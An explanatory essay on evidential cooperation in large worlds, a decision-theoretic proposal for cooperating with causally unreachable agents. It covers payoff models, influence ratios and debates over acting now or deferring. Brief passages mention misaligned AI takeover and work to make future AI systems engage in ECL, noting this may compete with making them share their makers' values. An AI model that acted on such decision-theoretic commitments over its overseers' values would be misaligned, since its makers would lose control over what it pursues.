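# How to act when it is unclear which distant agents one can cooperate with

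## How cooperation with unseen agents is supposed to work, and what is unsettled about it

Evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL) is a proposal in decision theory about how agents who can never affect one another might still gain by cooperating. When two agents reason alike, the choice of one is evidence about the choice of the other. In a universe with many such agents, some with different values, an agent who promotes the others' values has reason to expect that more of them are promoting hers. *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (Oesterheld, 2017) first set out the proposal in full, under the name multiverse-wide superrationality (MSR). The present name took over around 2018. The literature is small. Part of it came out of the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), a research organisation concerned with reducing suffering, although the topic is not among CLR's current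 priorities, according to its *Overview*.

Someone who accepts the proposal still does not know which distant agents reason as she does, what they want, or what compromise they would settle on. People who take the idea seriously have given three answers about what she should do in the meantime: act in broadly cooperative ways now, settle these questions first, or carry on as before. The differences between these answers are easier to understand from the basic argument, which starts with a two-player game.

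### A game against a near copy

Two players sit in separate rooms. Each can take 1 for herself or have 10 paid to the other. They choose once, without talking, and each cares only about her own payoff. The table lists her payoff first and the other player's second.

| | The other gives | The other takes |
|---|---|---|
| **She gives** | 10, 10 | 0, 11 |
| **She takes** | 11, 0 | 1, 1 |

In this one-shot prisoner's dilemma, a player gets 1 more by taking than by giving, whatever the other player does. But if both take, they get 1 each, while if both give, they get 10 each.

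Now suppose the other player is a near copy of the first. The two reason about unusual problems in the same way and differ only in small details, such as a childhood memory or the font of their instructions. Causal decision theory (CDT), the view that one should choose the act with the best expected effects, still favours taking. The first player's choice has no effect on her copy, and taking leaves her 1 better off whatever her copy does. She may well expect her copy to take too, but on the causal view that is a misfortune of her situation and no reason to act differently.

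Evidential decision theory (EDT) counts everything that an act is evidence for, and favours the act that would be the best news. If she learned that she had given, she could infer that her copy almost certainly gave too and expect a payoff near 10, compared with a payoff near 1 if she learned that she had taken. So under EDT she should give.

In 1983 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter reached the same verdict by a different argument, and called the reasoning superrationality. In Oesterheld's simplified retelling, twenty people receive the same letter and must answer C or D without conferring. Answering C adds \$2 to everyone else's payoff, and answering D adds \$5 to one's own. If all twenty answer D, each gets \$5, whereas if all answer C, each gets \$38. Hofstadter thought the word "choice" was misleading here, because participants work out the answer as a pupil works out 507 divided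 by 13. If there is a right answer, every participant who reasons well will reach it, so each should pick whatever would be best if all of them picked it. Oesterheld relies more on similarity between agents than on shared rationality, partly because no authority has assured the inhabitants of distant galaxies that they are all rational.

This can look like magic, since the copy was going to do whatever it was going to do, and her giving only changes what she expects. In CLR's *Commenting on MSR, Part 1*, an introduction to the idea, Lukas Gloor replies that in a lawful universe, flipping a light switch does not change what was going to happen either; in both cases, an agent picks the act that goes with the better prediction. Argument at this level tends to stop with the causal theorist's reply that the hand moves the switch but does nothing to the copy, and that this is exactly the difference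 she cares about.

An older objection to EDT is that it confuses symptoms with consequences. Oesterheld discusses Eliezer Yudkowsky's example of a gene that makes people prone both to chewing gum and to fatal throat abscesses, while the gum itself protects a little. In the example's study, 89 per cent of carriers who chew gum die, compared with 99 per cent of carriers who don't. Chewing is evidence of having the gene, so EDT seems to forbid it, although it can only help. Oesterheld has two replies. The first is that the correlation between near copies comes from two runs of the same reasoning, while the gum correlation comes from a gene, and some theories treat these cases differently. The second is that the people in the study presumably chewed from an urge, so someone who decides by applying EDT to the study's results learns nothing about her genes from her decision. The second reply is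 more useful because it defends EDT itself, but it also implies a limit on ECL, since an agent who gives for superrational reasons learns nothing about what people who reject such reasons will do.

Some decision theories other than EDT also recommend cooperating. Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, includes functional decision theory and some unorthodox variants of CDT among them, and Oesterheld stays neutral between all the theories that support superrationality. But CDT has more support among philosophers. Oesterheld cites a survey by David Bourget and David Chalmers on Newcomb's problem, in which a reliable predictor has filled a box or left it empty according to what it expected the player to do. About 30 per cent of respondents sided with CDT and about 20 per cent against it, and specialists in decision theory were especially likely to side with CDT.

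### How much correlation is enough

Exact copies are a limiting case, so the argument needs a version for weaker resemblance. Let $p$ be the probability that the other player gives if she gives, and $q$ the probability that the other gives if she takes. Giving is then worth $10p$ to her, and taking is worth $10q + 1$. Giving comes out ahead when

$$p - q > \frac{1}{10}.$$

The gap $p - q$ is her acausal influence over the other player. It is a difference between two conditional probabilities, and it measures how much her choosing an act raises the probability that the other takes the matching act, with no causal link between them. Oesterheld's general condition is that this influence must exceed what a player loses by helping divided by what a player gains from being helped. If helping loses a player 1 and being helped gains a player 10, the threshold is 0.1.

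Suppose the other player is 80 per cent likely to do whatever she does. Her influence is 0.8 minus 0.2, or 0.6, and giving is worth 8 against 3 for taking. Giving can still be the better choice when she expects much less of the other player. If she thinks the other will give with probability 0.2 when she gives and 0.05 when she takes, she expects the other to take either way, but giving is still worth 2 against 1.5. Her trust in the other player matters only through the gap between these two probabilities. The smaller the gap, the larger the benefit must be relative to the cost. At an influence of 0.6 the benefit has to exceed the cost by more than two thirds, and at 0.01 it has to be more than a hundred times the cost.

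Cooperation also requires less correlation with twenty players than with two. In the letter game, a participant who chooses C forgoes \$5 and gains \$2 for every additional cooperator, so her C must raise the expected number of other cooperators by more than 2.5. With nineteen other players, each one's probability of cooperating has to rise by about 13 percentage points on average, whereas with only one it would have to rise by an impossible 250 points.

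### From one copy to a large universe

Such reasoning rarely matters much on Earth, because people are not near copies of one another and usually have far better evidence about each other's behaviour than their own choices provide. Oesterheld therefore turns to places where nobody has this better evidence, and so he needs two further premises.

One is that the universe is very large and contains many civilisations. He uses "multiverse" loosely, for any physical theory on which there are vast numbers of agents beyond our reach, so an infinite space would qualify. A large enough number of agents can then make up for weak correlation. Suppose that 99.99 per cent of all agents do not correlate at all with her decision whether to cooperate, but a billion others do, and each of these is 1 percentage point more likely to cooperate if she does. She can expect ten million more cooperators than if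 she had refused. The uncorrelated majority may benefit without giving anything in return, but this does not affect the comparison.

The other premise is that agents care about what happens in places they cannot reach. Each cooperator acts only in her own region, so a distant agent can benefit her values only if they extend to that agent's region. Someone who cares only about her own experiences or her own planet has nothing to gain from such cooperation. Values that extend everywhere, including to places one can never causally affect, are called universe-wide values. Finnveden's draft *Implications of ECL* defines them more strictly, requiring that a large enough impact outside the region one can affect would dominate one's ranking of actions. He adds that the implications probably also matter to people who have only some values of this kind.

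Oesterheld illustrates the exchange with a person who wants only to reduce involuntary suffering and lives where little of it is left. She can reduce it slightly further, for a gain of 1 by her own values, or produce a gain of 100 for agents elsewhere who also want art, science and happy societies. Another agent, who cares mainly about art and interesting things, lives in a world already full of them, where much suffering remains that would be easy to relieve. Each is better placed to serve the other's values than her own. If their reasoning is similar enough, each has reason to do so, and both benefit. The purpose of cooperating is to obtain these gains from trade, which are what each party gains by its own values when all act on a compromise. They also require that each side can work out roughly what the other wants and has some power to provide it.

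This kind of cooperation also requires agents with different values to make correlated decisions. If an agent correlated only with those who shared her values, she would have nobody to trade with. Oesterheld argues that an agent's way of deciding is largely independent of her values, because decision theory concerns how to reach goals, not which goals to have. He imagines the letter game with twenty sadists whom the organiser rewards with hours of torture. The argument for choosing C applies to them as well as to anyone else. He also notes that Yudkowsky and Brian Tomasik both reject purely causal reasoning, though they hold very different values. Two people are weak evidence about the population of a universe, and Oesterheld grants that values and reasoning could be substantially correlated in practice even if they are independent in principle.

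A large universe also changes what she gives up by cooperating, which the billion-agent example leaves out. In the two-player game, she gave up only her own 1. In a large universe that 1 is negligible, but many of the agents she influences share her values. If she gives, more of them give too, and each forgoes a 1 that would have served those values. Finnveden concludes in *Asymmetric ECL* (2023) that relative influence is therefore what matters. If equal numbers of agents have her values and other values, and each giver still forgoes 1 to provide 10, giving is worthwhile when her influence over the agents with other values is more than a tenth of her influence over those with her own. The threshold is still 0.1, but it now applies to the ratio of the two influences. In the two-player game, the denominator was 1 because she has perfect influence over herself.

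This can make cooperation easier. In Finnveden's example, one agent wants paperclips but can make six staples with the resources needed for one paperclip. Another wants staples and can make either with the same resources. If each has 10 percentage points of influence over the other, there is no deal that both would want. Finnveden's test requires the product of the two influences and the two exchange rates to exceed 1, and here it is 0.1 × 0.1 × 6 × 1, or 0.06. Now suppose the universe is full of agents of both kinds, each with 20 percentage points of influence over her own kind. Each agent's influence over the other kind is then half her influence over her own, so the product rises to 0.5 × 0.5 × 6 × 1, or 1.5, and a deal exists. But adding more agents of both kinds does not help if an agent's influence over her own kind is vastly greater than her influence over everyone else.

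### Why nobody has to send, check or repay anything

Ordinary cooperation depends on people being able to affect one another. They help those who can help them back, watch for cheating and advertise their own good behaviour. Agents in causally separate regions can do none of this, but according to the evidential argument they don't need to in order to cooperate.

Oesterheld's donation circle shows why cooperation doesn't require repayment. Six players stand in a ring. Each can add \$5 to the next player's payoff or \$2 to her own, and no one can benefit the player who benefits her. The game has only one round, so players can't reward or punish each other later. But each player is in the same position as the one behind her, so her giving is evidence that she will receive. The agent she helps can be different from the agent who helps her, and in a universe of many civilisations they usually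 will be. Gloor, writing for CLR, concludes that one should help whichever values one can help most, and expect help from whoever is best placed to give it. An agent may even have reason to help those who can do nothing for her, since if she leaves them out, others may follow the same policy and leave her out. Oesterheld thinks it is safe to exclude only agents who do not cooperate superrationally at all.

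Cheating fails for a related reason. A player called Dennis might like the rule "cooperate, unless your name is Dennis". But every other player has the same kind of reason to exempt herself, so his adopting the rule is evidence that the others are exempting themselves too. Similarly, if he helps half-heartedly, that is evidence that others do the same. Pretending to cooperate gains him nothing, because the other players can't see him.

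Acausal trade, in the narrower sense of the term, differs from ECL in that each agent must model a particular partner. Two agents who cannot interact each simulate or otherwise predict the other, and each helps on condition that the other does. Each therefore has to model her partner well enough to establish that her own cooperation secures the partner's. In ECL, an agent instead uses her own decision to predict what everyone who decides in a relevantly similar way will do. This is less technically demanding, since present-day humans cannot simulate a distant mind. But Gloor says it is more demanding in another respect, because her decision has to be informative about agents who reason like her but want different things. He does not think that assumption is trivial. The two mechanisms may also overlap, because an agent who relies on a correlation has to ask whether it still holds once she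 takes it into account, and the agent at the other end faces the same question about her.

### What the cooperators would maximise

In the games above, everyone had the same two options, and it was obvious which acts matched. Distant agents don't all have the same options. Finnveden deals with this by letting "action" cover something as abstract as a way of deciding. For example, an agent can resolve to give weight to the values of those with whom she plausibly correlates. Agents in very different circumstances can resolve to do the same, each using whatever means she has.

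Oesterheld makes this resolution precise with a compromise utility function, which every cooperator would maximise under an ideal deal. The function is a weighted sum of the cooperators' individual utility functions. He gets this form from a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi, which assumes that whenever every cooperator likes one prospect at least as much as another, the compromise ranks it at least as high. Any compromise that meets this condition is equivalent to some weighted sum of the individual utility functions.

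All cooperators should also use the same weights. Suppose two agents each choose between 5 for herself and 6 for the other. If each weights her own values a quarter more heavily than the other's, both take the 5, and each ends up with 5 instead of 6. Treutlein proves more generally that all cooperators have to maximise the same weighted sum to reach an outcome where no party can be made better off without making another worse off. For many values, they can do this without coordinating. Total happiness, for example, is a sum over places, so each agent can attend to her own place and ignore what the others do. Values such as average happiness, which is not a sum over places, make the problem harder.

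No one can compute such a function for the actual universe, so in practice people use a cooperation heuristic, a simple rule meant to approximate it. Oesterheld's heuristic is to further other agents' goals whenever they gain much more from it than one loses.

### Four unsettled questions

Whether an agent should act on such a rule today depends on four things that nobody has settled.

1. Which decision theory is right? Under CDT, correlation with agents beyond her causal reach gives her no reason to help them. EDT and several of its non-causal rivals allow such a reason, though they differ on what becomes of it as she learns more about her situation.

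2. Which agents are correlated with her? There is no agreed method for telling when one agent's decision is evidence about another's, and near copies are the only easy case. DiGiovanni (2025), in *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding*, doubts that the correlation extends nearly as strongly to agents with other values, which are the ones that matter for trade.

3. What do those agents value? Evidence from Earth, about how evolution and culture shape what people care about, supports only rough guesses. In *Implications of ECL* Finnveden expects later actors to know a lot more.

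4. Which compromise would they pick? Utilities come with no common unit, so many sets of weights can claim to be fair, and the cooperators would have to arrive at matching ones without conferring. Treutlein treats this as a bargaining problem in which no actual bargaining can take place.

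## The case for broadly cooperative action now

Some people who take ECL seriously think an agent can act on it before anyone settles these questions. They think certain acts serve so many different values that she doesn't need to know which ones the agents correlated with her hold. If such an act also requires little sacrifice and she has ordinary reasons for it, she loses little even if ECL is wrong.

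*Cooperating with aliens and AGIs* (Chi and Aldred, 2024) proposes that such an agent should benefit the values of relevant other agents whenever she can do so more efficiently than she can benefit her own. The relevant agents are, roughly, those who also engage in ECL.

### Why she needs no list of partners

An agent can gain by giving to someone who cannot repay her, as in Oesterheld's donation circle. Chi and Aldred's smallest example is a circle of three agents who reason alike but have different acts and payoffs. Agent A can keep \$1, or add \$4 to B's payoff by clapping her hands. B can keep \$1, or add \$5 to C's payoff by whirring an antenna. C can keep \$2, or add \$7 to A's payoff by stamping a wheel. If all three see the choice as one between keeping money and giving it, A can expect \$7 if she gives and \$1 if she keeps.

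In the example, A knows all the payoffs and knows that the others reason as she does, but in the actual universe she would have to guess at both. Chi and Aldred expect successful agents to reason in somewhat similar ways, either because some ways of reasoning are correct or because some lead to success, but they note that this view is contested.

The second model has a million agents. 10,000 of them share her values, and she is indifferent to the values of the other 990,000. Each agent can produce \$1 worth of what it values, or produce \$3 worth and spread it evenly over the values of all million agents. Because 1 per cent of the agents share her values, 3 cents of every shared \$3 serve those values. Her choice raises by 0.002 the probability that an agent with her values makes the same choice, and by 0.001 the probability that an agent with other values does. The table shows how much she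 can expect each choice to produce for her own values.

| Where the value comes from | If she keeps | If she shares |
|---|---|---|
| Her own act | \$1.00 | \$0.03 |
| Her influence over agents with her values | \$20.00 | \$0.60 |
| Her influence over agents with other values | \$0 | \$29.70 |
| **Total, rounded** | **\$21** | **\$30** |

Sharing is worth more than keeping, almost entirely because of the agents with other values. As in Finnveden's *Asymmetric ECL*, the result depends on the ratio of her influence over agents with other values to her influence over agents with her own values. Chi and Aldred set this ratio at a half for illustration. Sharing is no longer worth more when the ratio falls to about a third. At a tenth, sharing is worth about \$7, compared with \$21 for keeping.

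The absolute size of her influence matters less, but only if the population is large enough. If both probabilities were ten times smaller, the two choices would be almost equal in the million-agent model, at \$3.00 for keeping and \$3.06 for sharing. If they were a hundred times smaller, keeping would be worth \$1.20 and sharing \$0.33, because the dollar she can simply take would make up most of the total. A larger universe restores the original result. With a billion agents in the same proportions and the probabilities ten times smaller, sharing is worth about \$3,030 and keeping about \$2,000.

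### What she would do differently

A policy of helping others' values is of little use to someone who doesn't know what helps them. Oesterheld concedes that nobody can now work out what ECL recommends on issues such as mass surveillance or the death penalty. He thinks someone in this position can still take two kinds of action, though he offers most of his suggestions as ideas to consider further.

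The first kind of action requires no knowledge of other agents' values, as long as somebody will have that knowledge later. A person can research what the cooperators want and how a compromise would work, or spread the idea of ECL itself. Oesterheld estimates that someone who persuades just two other people doubles her impact compared with cooperating alone. He also wants future AI systems to reason well about decision theory so that they can work out a compromise themselves.

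The second kind uses the little that people do know. Few extraterrestrials will care about the Bible or the United States, but many probably care about satisfying the preferences of some other agents, because evolution tends to favour reciprocity. Oesterheld infers that a cooperator should move resources from concerns peculiar to herself or her group to widely shared ones, such as justice, welfare and freedom. The compromise utility function gives each peculiar concern only a tiny weight, and one act can rarely serve many of them at once. An act that serves a shared concern, however, benefits everyone who has it. He is not certain of this. Some people care almost exclusively about their own well-being until they have enough of it, and those who care only about peculiar things would lose from the shift.

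The same reasoning changes what she should advocate. Oesterheld, though primarily a utilitarian himself, suggests promoting a mix of moral concerns over any single theory, since most cooperators presumably care about more than welfare. He also advises against campaigns that push values in opposite directions. Suppose she cares more about suffering than most people do, and campaigns for others to do the same at the expense of nature or happiness. This makes it more likely that agents who care less than average about suffering are campaigning for the opposite on their own planets, and the efforts cancel out. The exception is when her whole civilisation's values are far from the average of the cooperators' values. Then all the cooperators may gain somewhat if each tries to move their own civilisation towards that average.

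*Implications of ECL* gives a more detailed version of this argument. A supporter of faction A can compete with faction B for influence, or work on something both factions want, such as reducing the risk of human extinction. If she chooses the common project, A loses a little influence on her planet. But if support for B is compatible with good reasoning about decisions, some distant supporter of B probably faces the same choice with the factions reversed and reasons about it similarly. Her choosing the common project is evidence that he does too, in which case A gains a little influence on his planet.

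Finnveden gives only the direction of this effect, but an example with invented numbers shows what it depends on. Suppose that fighting gains 3 for one's own faction and takes 3 from the other, while the common project is worth 2 to each. If both supporters fight, A gains 3 on one planet and loses 3 on the other, for a total of 0. If both choose the common project, A gains 2 on each planet, for a total of 4. A loses 1 whenever one of its own supporters switches from fighting to the common project, and gains 5 whenever a supporter of B does, because it avoids a loss of 3 and receives 2. A supporter of A should therefore switch if her influence over supporters of B is more than a fifth of her influence over supporters of A.

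Finnveden doubts that this matters much in practice. The contests that might shape the future, such as those between AI laboratories or between the United States and China, don't seem to him to be about universe-wide values. He thinks the idea applies better to longtermists, who prioritize the very long-run future. Some longtermists have upside-focused values and want to bring about as much good as possible, while others have downside-focused values and want to make bad outcomes less likely, usually by reducing suffering. People in both groups already think about ECL in similar ways, so a correlation between them is more plausible than one with an arbitrary alien.

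In *Implications of ECL*, Finnveden advises each group to take high-leverage opportunities to help the other, and its members to choose their work somewhat less by their values and somewhat more by their comparative advantage. For example, a person with downside-focused values might be unusually well placed to increase both the probability and the quality of a future that upside-focused people want, with only a small delay to her own projects. Finnveden also advises members to avoid acts that benefit their own values but considerably harm the other group's.

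How far she should go depends on the same ratio of influences as before. When an upside-focused person helps downside-focused values, this is evidence that distant upside-focused people do likewise, and also that distant downside-focused people help upside-focused values. If it is equally strong evidence for both, she should be about as willing to help the other group's values as her own. It might be equally strong, because the argument for cooperating is almost the same whichever values one starts from. But her decision may be evidence mainly about people who are especially similar to her, and shared values may be part of that similarity. Finnveden is quite uncertain, but guesses that his decisions are at least 10 per cent as much evidence about people with other values as about people with his own, and that he should therefore care at least 10 per cent as much about their values as about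 his. He uses weights of this sort in a formula in *How ECL changes the value of interventions that broadly benefit distant civilizations*.

The guess summarises one person's intuitions, and if the true figure were near the lower end of the guess, it would support less cooperation than the examples suggest. A figure of 10 per cent is too low in Chi and Aldred's model, because sharing only triples the value produced, and in the faction example, where the threshold was a fifth. If the common project were worth 2.7 to each faction, however, A would lose 0.3 for each of its own supporters who switched and gain 5.7 for each of B's who did, so any ratio above about 5 per cent would be enough. With a weight of 10 per cent, an agent should help others when they gain more than ten times what she loses, and otherwise get on with her own work.

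Two further items on Finnveden's list depend on what agents beyond Earth value. One concerns people who think that suffering is bad wherever it occurs, but that a good future has to get many specifically human things right. Such a person may have many more allies in the universe against suffering than for her idea of a good future. If ten times as many agents share her view of suffering, but correlate with her only half as strongly on average, reducing suffering becomes five times as valuable to her as it was before she took ECL into account. Finnveden has thought about this item less than about any other on his list.

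The other item is extinction from causes other than AI. If humanity died out, alien civilisations would settle some of the space that humans would have reached, so an agent who gives weight to alien values should worry slightly less about extinction. Finnveden estimates that no alien civilisation could reach about a third of the space that humanity could reach first. If there is also only a one-in-three chance that intelligence would not evolve again on Earth, roughly a tenth of the space would stay empty. Even someone who cared about alien values as much as her own would therefore value preventing extinction at least a tenth as much as before. Finnveden would be surprised if ECL gave alien values more than half the weight of one's own, and he thinks the effect is unlikely to cut the value of preventing extinction by more than half.

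### Goods that everyone values a little

Oesterheld's suggestion to favour widely shared concerns could yield much larger gains than an exchange of favours between groups. *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026), an essay from the research organisation Forethought, imagines a future society of a million people who each own a distant galaxy. Each person can fill her galaxy with simulations of herself or with something everyone values, such as civilisations of happy, flourishing people. She values simulations of herself a thousand times as much as the shared good, and places practically no value on other people's simulations. Doubling the amount of either good doubles its value to her.

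In this example, a million people each control one galaxy. Each values a galaxy of her own simulations at 1 and a galaxy of the shared good at 0.001. Without an agreement, they all produce simulations and each gets 1. If they all switch to the shared good, each gets a million galaxies worth 0.001 apiece, or 1,000. Everyone is a thousand times better off, although each has given up what she wanted most. By contrast, two people who blend different ideals can at best make both of their galaxies perfect by both standards, which doubles what each would have had alone.

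The shared good is a moral public good, meaning that many people want it to exist for moral reasons and all of them benefit from it, whoever provides it. This gives each person a reason to leave that to others. If the other 999,999 people switch and she does not, she gets 999.999 from their galaxies and 1 from her own, just under 1,001 in total. Governments deal with this problem by taxing people. Forethought is more doubtful about voluntary contracts. A contract that needs every signature fails if one person refuses, but if it needs only 90 per cent, each person is tempted to refuse and hope that enough others will sign.

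ECL removes this temptation, just as it left Dennis nothing to gain from exempting himself. An agent who relies on it has to compare how many correlated agents share her concern for the public good with how many share her peculiar concern. If she wants only simulations of herself, the second group consists of her exact copies. With the values in the example, she should switch if the first group is more than 1,000 times as large as the second. If members of the first group correlate with her only 1 per cent as strongly as her copies do, that group has to be more than 100,000 times as large, which is still a modest requirement in a vast universe. The argument would apply even to a dictator, who has nobody on Earth to trade with.

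Forethought therefore tentatively recommends encouraging ECL. Its essay supports this more directly than it supports any change in how people spend their money today, because the scenario concerns people who already control galaxies. The scenario also assumes that people want more of both goods without limit. Someone who always gives a fixed share of her income to good causes, however much good each dollar does, would not shift any money towards the shared good. Many people today seem to behave like this. The essay reports disagreement among its contributors about how closely agents' peculiar values correlate with their ways of making decisions, and so about how large the gains would be. Many agents may also value things that are not good. Forethought's examples include excessive punishment of wrongdoers, and vast nature preserves that it would consider worthless.

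### What ECL adds to ordinary decency

Much of the advice to cooperate broadly also applies to anyone who lives among people they disagree with. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reasons to Be Nice to Other Value Systems* (2014), Brian Tomasik recommends helping other value systems whenever one can help them significantly with little sacrifice. Most of his reasons have nothing to do with distant agents.

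He imagines two clubs that promote rival text editors, Emacs and Vi, at the same fair. An hour spent organising the fair brings each club 10 new members, while an hour spent on a club's own booth brings it 15 and the rival none. Each club counts a new member for its rival as half a loss, so an hour of organising is worth 5 to it (10 minus 5) and an hour on its booth is worth 15. If both clubs spend an hour on their booths, each ends up with 7.5 (15 minus 7.5), but if both organise, each ends up with 10 (20 minus 10). Each club still does better by working on its booth whatever the other does, so this is another prisoner's dilemma.

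Unlike agents in separate galaxies, the clubs will meet again next year. People remember favours and talk about who did them, and each act of cooperation strengthens a norm that protects everyone. A club member might also come to prefer the other editor. *Gains from Trade through Compromise* (Tomasik, 2013) also argues that rivals for power may each expect more from a compromise than from a winner-take-all fight.

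A sceptic can conclude that ECL is only ordinary decency under another name. Oesterheld partly agrees, because he thinks superrationality rarely matters between humans. In a passage he contributed to the Center on Long-Term Risk essay, he doubts that his saving a stranger from drowning would be much evidence that others would save him. So any practical difference ECL makes has to come from acts for which the ordinary reasons are weak or missing.

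Oesterheld describes one such act. Two groups on Earth are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and the other group gets 0. A third party who cares about neither group's goals would ordinarily do nothing. But if both groups' values are equally common among distant cooperators, ECL gives her a reason to act as if both payoffs were her own. She would then value mutual cooperation at 4, one-sided cooperation at 3 and mutual defection at 2, so she should put some effort into persuading either group to cooperate, even if nobody ever finds out.

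The advice also changes for someone who is a player in the dilemma. Tomasik would have the player stop helping a group that defects against them. But a player who counts both sides' payoffs prefers to cooperate in a single round even with a certain defector, because the total is then 3 rather than 2. Over many rounds, this would teach the other side that it gains by defecting, and Oesterheld allows that the player might have to punish it to some extent. The aim would be mutual cooperation, and the player would still count the other side's gains in the total.

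Ordinary prudence and ECL also favour different beneficiaries. Tomasik's rule applies more strongly the more powerful the other value system is, because powerful neighbours can return favours. Under ECL, a value's claim to help depends on how common and how powerful it is among correlated agents elsewhere, so a value with few supporters on Earth might deserve a lot of help. Finnveden's small discount on extinction is an extreme case, since no alien civilisation would ever know that someone had considered its interest in empty space. Ordinary prudence also wouldn't lead anyone to research the compromise or recruit others to ECL.

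These additions weaken the claim that acting now has little downside. If ECL is wrong, a person who helped her rivals with little sacrifice still has their gratitude and a good reputation. She gains much less from having spent years promoting ECL, or from having decided not to fund extinction prevention because aliens might use the space instead.

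## The case for settling the questions first

An agent who doubts that broadly cooperative acts are as safe as they look can wait until she knows more. She could do the research now and act on the results. She could leave the questions to better-informed successors and protect their ability to answer them. Or she could try to keep people and early AI systems from acting on a theory that nobody yet understands well. One person can favor all three, but the arguments for them differ, as does the work they require.

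### Why today's verdict might not last

In *Can you control the past* (2021), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith accepts the basic argument for cooperating with a copy, and thinks that someone with a perfect deterministic twin can, in effect, decide what the twin does light-years away. But he strongly suspects that any attempt to influence agents across a multiverse with our present understanding will look very misguided in hindsight, even if the decision theory behind it is right. Better arguments for EDT would therefore not answer his warning.

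Carlsmith has in mind a pattern that Bostrom (2014), in *Crucial Considerations and Wise Philanthropy*, calls a deliberation ladder, a series of considerations about the same goal, each strong enough to reverse the conclusion the previous one supported. Bostrom's example is whether to vote in a national election. A citizen should vote, because she can help elect the better candidate. But one vote almost never decides an election, so she should spend the time on something else. However, the result affects millions of lives, so even a one-in-several-million chance of deciding it justifies voting. But her vote can only matter if the election is close, and in that case about half the voters are backing the wrong candidate. So either the candidates are about equally good or voters are very poor judges, and in both cases she may as well stay at home. She might reply that she is a better judge than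 most, but nearly everyone believes that. Bostrom adds several more steps and stops because he has run out of energy.

In Carlsmith's discussion of voting, the citizen lives on an island with no contact with the other voters. If her voting is evidence that they vote too, EDT gives her a reason to vote. But few people vote for that reason, so her decision may be evidence mainly about other enthusiasts for unusual decision theories. Yet many people may follow a rough version of the same reasoning without putting it into words. Carlsmith regards the strength of these correlations as an empirical question and doesn't claim to know the answer.

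Finnveden's small discount on preventing extinction from causes other than AI is open to similar reversals. It might lead a longtermist to move some money towards preventing a takeover by misaligned AI, meaning AI with values very different from those its makers intended. But *Implications of ECL* notes that ECL might also make a takeover slightly less bad, if distant AIs share the values of the AI that took over and cooperate with agents like us. The two discounts would then partly cancel. Yet those distant AIs may be too unlike humans for any correlation to hold, or may not care what happens elsewhere, which would restore some of the reason for moving the money. Finnveden thinks both effects are minor, so these reversals change only a small adjustment.

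Bostrom suggests several reasons why some goals produce so many reversals. One is that billions of people have tried to live good ordinary lives and have learned from the results, but someone whose concerns extend across the universe cares mostly about things that nobody has experienced. ECL is an extreme case, since a cooperator will never find out what the distant agents did.

The pattern is a reason for low confidence in any conclusion, including that she should carry on as before. In *Evidential cooperation in large worlds potential objections* (2024), a companion to their explainer, Chi and Aldred make a related point about unforeseen effects. If her choices are evidence about strange and distant events, that remains true whether or not she pays attention, so she can't avoid the problem by ignoring ECL.

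### Doing the research now

Research is worth most when the answer could change what someone does, and answering some of the open questions about ECL could do that. In the million-agent model, the choice between sharing and keeping depends on the ratio of an agent's influence over those with other values to her influence over those who share her values. Finnveden's rough guess about his own ratio doesn't settle that choice, but a better estimate could. Chi and Aldred call the ratio highly contested and recommend investigating it.

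Starting would not take long. They estimate that a suitable person who knew nothing about ECL or decision theory could reach the frontier of ECL research after about three months of half-time study. In 2024 they knew of no organisation that specialised in it.

Ignorance also weakens the case for cooperating. If an agent predictably fails to help others, those others have nothing to gain from a policy of cooperating with agents like her. She can't simply rely on agents who know how to help her, for the same reason that Dennis couldn't exempt himself. Chi and Aldred think she should instead cooperate if agents on average know enough about one another's values to make cooperation worthwhile. By the same reasoning, if she tries to learn what others want, this is some evidence that they are trying to learn what she wants.

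These arguments support doing research, but they don't show that she should wait until it is finished before acting. Oesterheld recommends research alongside cooperative action, as do Chi and Aldred. Bostrom comes closer to recommending a delay. He advises people on a deliberation ladder to invest in more analysis and to avoid hasty acts, particularly irrevocable ones. But he also advises them to assume that a striking new argument changes the value of their options less than it first seems to. Someone who follows that advice adjusts her plans a little when she meets the argument for ECL, without waiting for the research to end.

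### Leaving the questions to successors

*Implications of ECL* gives two reasons why later actors will be better placed to act on ECL. They will know much more about which values exist in the universe. They will also face immediate decisions about how to use the universe's resources, and those decisions should take other civilisations' preferences into account. People today can concentrate on handing the future to a competent and healthy civilisation, and trust it to make those decisions. Finnveden thinks it very important that humanity eventually understands ECL deeply, but he would let that civilisation settle most questions about what humanity should eventually do.

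Chi and Aldred suggest that a later civilisation might gain some of this greater knowledge through observation, by meeting aliens in its own region and extrapolating from them to aliens beyond its reach. It might also be more intelligent, for instance because it has advanced AI. But meeting aliens would not show it whether EDT is correct. DiGiovanni doubts that ECL can guide the actions of humans and early AIs, and thinks it probably cannot guide advanced superintelligences either. If he is right, our successors could know far more about alien values than we do and still have no use for ECL, though they might be better able to establish that he is right.

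To protect our descendants' ability to answer these questions, Finnveden mainly suggests making it more likely that humanity builds a philosophically competent civilisation. He remarks that people already knew this was important, and ECL gives them another reason to do it. Oesterheld wants to ensure that our descendants cooperate, because he expects them to be smarter and better at finding out how to benefit other cooperators. But ensuring this means deciding for them that ECL works. If ECL turns out to be a mistake, a competent civilisation without that commitment can drop it, while one whose ancestors committed it to cooperating might be unable to.

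Chi and Aldred would instead leave the details of who the partners are to the future and act in broadly cooperative ways meanwhile. They also want people to start working now to make future AI systems more likely to engage in ECL. In their view, this doesn't postpone cooperation, because it places humanity among the civilisations that genuinely try to cooperate, all of which benefit from the ones that succeed. The work matters most if later thinkers' conclusions about ECL depend on what people do now. It may compete with efforts to make AI systems share their makers' values.

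### Keeping people and early AI systems from acting on it

People who follow a decision theory they only half understand can suffer losses that a better version would avoid. Carlsmith discusses a case in which a reliable predictor sends a homeowner a letter asking for money. The predictor sends it only if the house has termites and she will not pay, or if it has no termites and she will pay. If she pays, she can infer that there are no termites. Termites would do far more damage than the payment, so under EDT, as usually understood, she should pay. But paying does not protect the house. It only makes her the kind of person who gets such letters when her house has no termites, and if the predictor repeats the trick every day, she pays every day. If she stopped paying, she would get a letter only when she had termites.

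Carlsmith still leans weakly towards EDT over CDT as a theory, but he says that trying to follow EDT in practice seems more likely to lead to silly behaviour. He also says that people should generally avoid doing things that look stupid by ordinary standards.

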